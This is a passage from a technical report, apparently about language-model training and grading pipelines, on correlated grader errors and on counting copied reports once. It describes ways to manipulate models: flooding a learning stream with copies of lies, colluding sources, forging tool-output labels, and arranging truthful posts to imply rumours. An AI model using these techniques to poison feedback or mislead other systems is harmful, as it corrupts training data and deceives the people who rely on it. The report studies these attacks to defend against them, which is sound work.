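A developer can measure this overlap with a sample of items that have trusted answers, such as those from audits. Each grader judges every item without seeing the others' verdicts, and the developer records which verdicts are wrong. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 60 of 300 items, and both are wrong on 36. Chance predicts an overlap of 12 items, or 4%, but the actual overlap is 12%. Rearranging the formula for shared errors gives

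$$\rho=\frac{0.12-0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.8}=0.5$$

and the two graders are worth $2/1.5$, or about 1.3 independent ones. For a larger panel, the developer averages the correlations over all pairs. It is also worth including the model in training as if it were a grader, to see which graders share its mistakes.

In Kohli's data, the effective number settled at about 200 to 300 items. Liu also found that a few hundred labelled problems were enough to predict a panel's accuracy. But Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made roughly 100 errors on 300 items. Graders that are wrong 5% of the time would need about 2,000 items to make as many. The sample should also come from the subjects the pipeline grades, since overlap on mathematics may be a poor guide to overlap on medical advice.

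Measuring how often every grader fails on the same item takes a separate count and usually a larger sample. Chen's 17 failures in 330 problems are compatible with a true rate from 3.0% to 8.1%. Even if at least one grader succeeded on each of 300 items, the true rate could still be about 1%. The items that every grader got wrong are worth rechecking, because faulty answer keys will be concentrated there.

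Where trusted answers are scarce, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking graders about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two graders both accept both claims, they share an error, and the developer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. For example, two graders might both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 also both accept the true one. The developer would then know that they share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other 4, both graders accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the developer can't distinguish from a correct judgment without an answer key.

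## Can reports with a common source be recognised and counted once?

Language models often treat copies of a report as extra evidence, and stating that the copies share a source doesn't reliably help. Software can merge verbatim copies and many machine-made rewrites before they reach a model, but it misses most stories that journalists have rewritten from one source, and it can't link reports from people who have agreed to tell the same lie. Recording each report's source removes the need to infer it, but developers still have to decide how much a second report from the same source should count.

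### How models judge reprints

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content.

They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models had no knowledge of their own to rely on. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The last column shows the results when a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

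| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report should persuade a model no more often than one, but Llama 3.2 and phi4, two small open models, accepted far more lies when given three. The note made no significant difference to either model. The names of the outlets also affected the results. When all three copies came from one outlet, phi4 accepted 62% of the lies and Llama 3.2 accepted none. Ten copies persuaded both models less often than three, for reasons that are unclear.

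Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note too strongly. It had accepted 64% of the lies after one report and should have accepted about as many after three copies from one source, but it accepted none. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so a mistaken note could block true reports. When the researchers let it answer "unsure", it did so every time. A similar note on three differently worded reports lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 36%.

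### Learning from a stream of copies

Metales and colleagues also simulated a small model that keeps learning from the news. Each news stream contained 500 true claims and 171 lies, and the model trained only on claims that passed a test. Every lie appeared as one original report and ten copies. A simulated detector grouped copies into chains and recognised each copy 92% of the time, the rate the researchers had measured for lightly edited reprints.

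Simple counting worked badly. A rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie but only 25% of the true claims. A rule that required two separate chains still accepted 57% of the lies, because an undetected copy looked like a second source and the chance of missing at least one of ten copies was $1-0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$. This rule also rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source.

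Letting a language model judge each claim after seeing only the earliest report from each chain worked better. Phi4 accepted 33% of copied lies this way, down from 57% when it saw every report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 47%, down from 63%. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 percentage points for any of the four judges.

With phi4 as the judge, removing copies also reduced the share of lies about invented people that the model learned in training, from 83% to 51%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share hardly changed, because that judge usually accepted the first report, and removing copies can't correct a judge that accepts any single source.

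### Copies in different words

The detector compared short runs of words, so it failed on reworded text. Three language models each rewrote the same 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a test based on names, dates, figures and quotations. The test treated a later article as a copy if more than 60% of these items in it also appeared in an earlier one. It caught 91% of phi4's plain rewrites and 74% of its rewrites with invented details added. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

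The test was much weaker on ordinary journalism. It recognised only 17% of the 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, probably because journalists add names and figures of their own. A pipeline that relied on it would count most such articles as separate sources.

The researchers then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both detectors on the articles. They compared the lies each judge accepted when it saw every report with those it accepted when it saw only one report per chain.

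| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Collusion | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for verbatim copies is too favourable because the researchers found those copies with the same detector. The results for rewrites are more informative, and they are better than the 91% detection rate might suggest, partly because most of the missed rewrites came from a few original articles. For most lies, the test caught all ten copies.

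The method lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points, and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by 10 points. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones, so removing copies reduced its acceptance of both.

The method failed completely against colluding sources. Two outlets agreed on a lie and reported it separately, so there was no copy to remove. Bara's proof implies that text alone can't always distinguish such an agreement from independent corroboration.

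### When counting once loses information

A second report from the same source may add evidence, for example when a laboratory repeats a measurement. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured what a pipeline loses by ignoring this extra evidence. They used two sources that each gave three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated, and told the models the exact correlation. Because they knew this value, they could calculate the correct probability for every set of reports.

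The table shows how much a second and third agreeing report add, counting one independent report as 1. It also shows the error of three simple rules, measured as the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the correct one.

| Correlation within a source | Value of second report | Value of third report | Error if every report counts | Error if only the first counts | Error if each source's majority counts |
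|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

If an answer starts at even odds, three agreeing reports from one source make it 87% likely to be right when the correlation between reports is 0, 74% when it is 0.3, and 65% when it is 1. Counting only the first report is right for exact copies, but does worse than counting every report when the correlation is 0 or 0.3. Taking the majority answer from each source does better than keeping its first report whenever the correlation is below 1. It also avoids letting the first report decide the source's whole vote, which matters because an attacker might be able to arrange which report arrives first.

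Shao and colleagues then instructed four recent models to use only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had given almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction, followed it perfectly. When the reports were actually independent, their error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points.

The instruction helped models that had been making mistakes, but not always. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give too much weight to reports from one source. With the instruction, its error rose by 0.030 when the reports were independent and fell by 0.030 when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the starting probability instead of using the reports. With independent reports, it matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. Checking whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor way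 to tell whether the instruction helps.

Shao and colleagues recommend running the model on items with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the squared errors of its probabilities. A milder note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting usually helped little, but it never raised any of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002.

These results are more encouraging than those for reprints, since two models weighed dependent evidence almost perfectly. But the models were given numbers that real pipelines rarely have. In a later test that described the correlation only in words, the same two models gave the fully informed answer in 32% and 44% of cases, compared with 100% with the numbers.

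### Labels that anyone can write

Unchecked source labels can mislead a model. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers. All nine accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user said only that they believed it. Presenting the answer as a tool's output also raised acceptance in every model, although no tool had produced it.

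A tool label can also stop a model's original preference from affecting its final choice. Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight each model's original preference between the right and wrong answers had in its final choice, with 1 meaning full weight. For one small Gemma model, the weight was 0.60 when the wrong answer came from a user and zero when it appeared to come from a tool.

If a model judges sources by text alone, anyone who can write that text can pass it off as a calculator's output and have it trusted as such, or make one report look like several. Kawada and Kellis propose using a secret key to make a code for each tool's output, attaching the code to the output, and having software outside the conversation check it. The signed records described earlier could serve the same purpose for feedback.

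Another result from the experiments seems to conflict with the one on reprints. Models largely discounted an exact repeat of a tool message but gave more weight to a second, distinct message. The labels may explain the difference. Metales and colleagues gave each copy a different outlet's name, and when they used one name for all three, Llama 3.2 accepted no lies. Models may notice repetition more easily when nothing suggests a second source.

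A model that detects a problem may still not act on it. In another test by Kawada and Kellis, twelve models checked proposed solutions to logic puzzles. When solutions they had rejected came up while they were solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of them. Having software group the copies before the model sees them is therefore safer than asking the model to discount them.

### Five readers of one feed

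Several agents can make the same mistake without copying one another's reports. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to arrange truthful social media posts so that the posts suggested a rumour without stating it. In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo* mentioned a police officer near the start and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he had been the first victim, but the posts did not establish the order of the deaths.

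The researchers tested 1,090 rumours from six news events on 14 models. Twelve models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. For each rumour, five agents running the same model read the same feed separately. A majority of the agents still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A further model that reviewed the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

Grouping the five reports under one source would stop a pipeline from treating their agreement as corroboration, but it would not correct the mistake, because a single agent's report was usually wrong too. Someone also has to check whether the feed supports the conclusion.

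Hu and colleagues built a monitor that looks for a single post that, if accurate, would establish the claim. Giving its assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. But about two-thirds of the claims in this test were rumours, which favours any method that makes models more sceptical. The monitor found direct support for only 39% of the claims that weren't rumours, so a pipeline that required such support would reject most of them. The monitor also can't recognise a conclusion that follows only from several posts together.

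### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies need different information, and each can discard good evidence.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can wrongly discard | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates | Verbatim and lightly edited copies | Independent reports that use the same words | The text of each report |
| Keeping one report per root | Copies in any wording | New details and corrections in later readings | The root of each report |
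| Discounting by correlation | Partial overlap between reports | Real support, if the estimated correlation is too high | Which reports overlap, and by how much |
| Carrying authenticated source records | Forged source labels and altered histories | Honest reports without a valid record | Who made each report and what they used |

Removing near-duplicates takes little compute and works on old data, but it can confuse shared formatting with copying. Metales and colleagues found 27 errors in a sample of 150 matches, all caused by text such as login pages and report templates. The method also doesn't work for bare preference labels, because ten honest raters who prefer response A produce ten identical labels without copying each other.

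Keeping one report per root deals with rewording, because the root stays the same when the words change. But if the reports are separate readings of a document, this rule discards whatever the later readings add. Discounting by correlation keeps part of that information. For three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3, the formula given earlier for the effective number of reports gives 1.88. The exact value in the test by Shao and colleagues is 1.70, so the formula is a reasonable approximation there. An incorrect correlation can cause a larger error. If the reports are independent but the developer assumes a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 1.36 instead of 3.

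Authenticated records supply the roots that the other methods need, but they don't determine how much weight each report should get. Bara points out that a list of common roots shows where reports overlap but not how strongly their errors are correlated. The records also can't reveal an unrecorded agreement between colluding sources.

Guessing a report's source from its text is a poor substitute for recording it. Armstrong (*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, 2026) trained software to tell which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, but only 53.1% after another model paraphrased them and 29.0% after a change of style. Armstrong also used a source detector to choose training examples. Over three rounds of training, the resulting models got worse about as fast as models trained on examples chosen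 by a different score, though the test was too small to rule out a modest difference.

Models can learn to use source records when they have them. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models invented reports that stated which earlier report each one came from. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repetitions of the same evidence still shifted the models' log-odds by about 1 on average, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 73%.

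The researchers then added a penalty for changing an answer when a report brought no new evidence, and another for responding wrongly when it did. This reduced the shift by 89–91%, and the models still responded to new observations. The method depends on correct source records because the models did not learn to discover hidden connections.

### Grouping feedback by root

A feedback record could include a field for its evidence root. If a label comes from a log entry copied from an earlier label, both labels should carry the same root. The field should allow several roots, because a report may combine sources. Huang and colleagues handle such cases by listing every root behind a set of reports and counting each one once. If one report rests on root 1, a second repeats it and a third adds root 2, the three reports have two roots in total.

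For a preference label, the root should normally be the act of judging, not the pair of responses. If the pair were the root, five people who judged it independently would share a root, and the pipeline would discard four good opinions. But if all five relied on one chatbot's advice, the records should also list that advice as a common root.

Grouping the labels before weighting them prevents copies from dominating a pair. Let $m_g$ be the number of labels for a pair that share root $g$, and let $\rho_g$ be the correlation between their errors. A reward model could then minimise

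$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_g \frac{1}{1+\rho_g(m_g-1)}\sum_{i\in g}\log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability the model assigns to label $i$. For exact copies, $\rho_g=1$, so each of three copies gets a weight of one third. In the earlier example, where three copies of a model's label opposed one person's judgment, this restores the tie.

Repeated scores from one grader carry more information than copies of a single score, but less than independent labels. Suppose a grader judges a pair ten times and always prefers A, while three people independently prefer B. If every label counts fully, A gets 10 of 13 votes and the fitted chance of preferring A is 77%. If the ten scores are treated as having a common source and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as $10/8.2$, or about 1.2 labels. The people's labels still count as three, so the chance of preferring A falls to 29%.

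Developers can estimate the correlation from audited items, as they would for a panel of graders. They also need to measure it between labels with different roots, because the formula above treats those labels as independent and would overvalue agreement between graders that share mistakes.

One faulty source can also affect many pairs. A grader that has read the wrong opening date for a museum may mislabel a hundred pairs of answers about it. If each pair has only one label, weighting labels within pairs has no effect. But a search for labels that depend on that source would find all hundred, and developers could check the date once before using any of them. They could also limit the combined weight of labels that depend on one unverified document.

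The pipeline should assign roots itself when it creates or copies a record. If users could set the root, an attacker could give each copy a new one to gain influence, or give honest votes the same one to suppress them. Counting each old record without a root as independent would reward anyone who removed the field, while treating all such records as one source would waste years of honest feedback. Developers could group these records by account and time, then check on audited items whether the new weights make the reward model more accurate.
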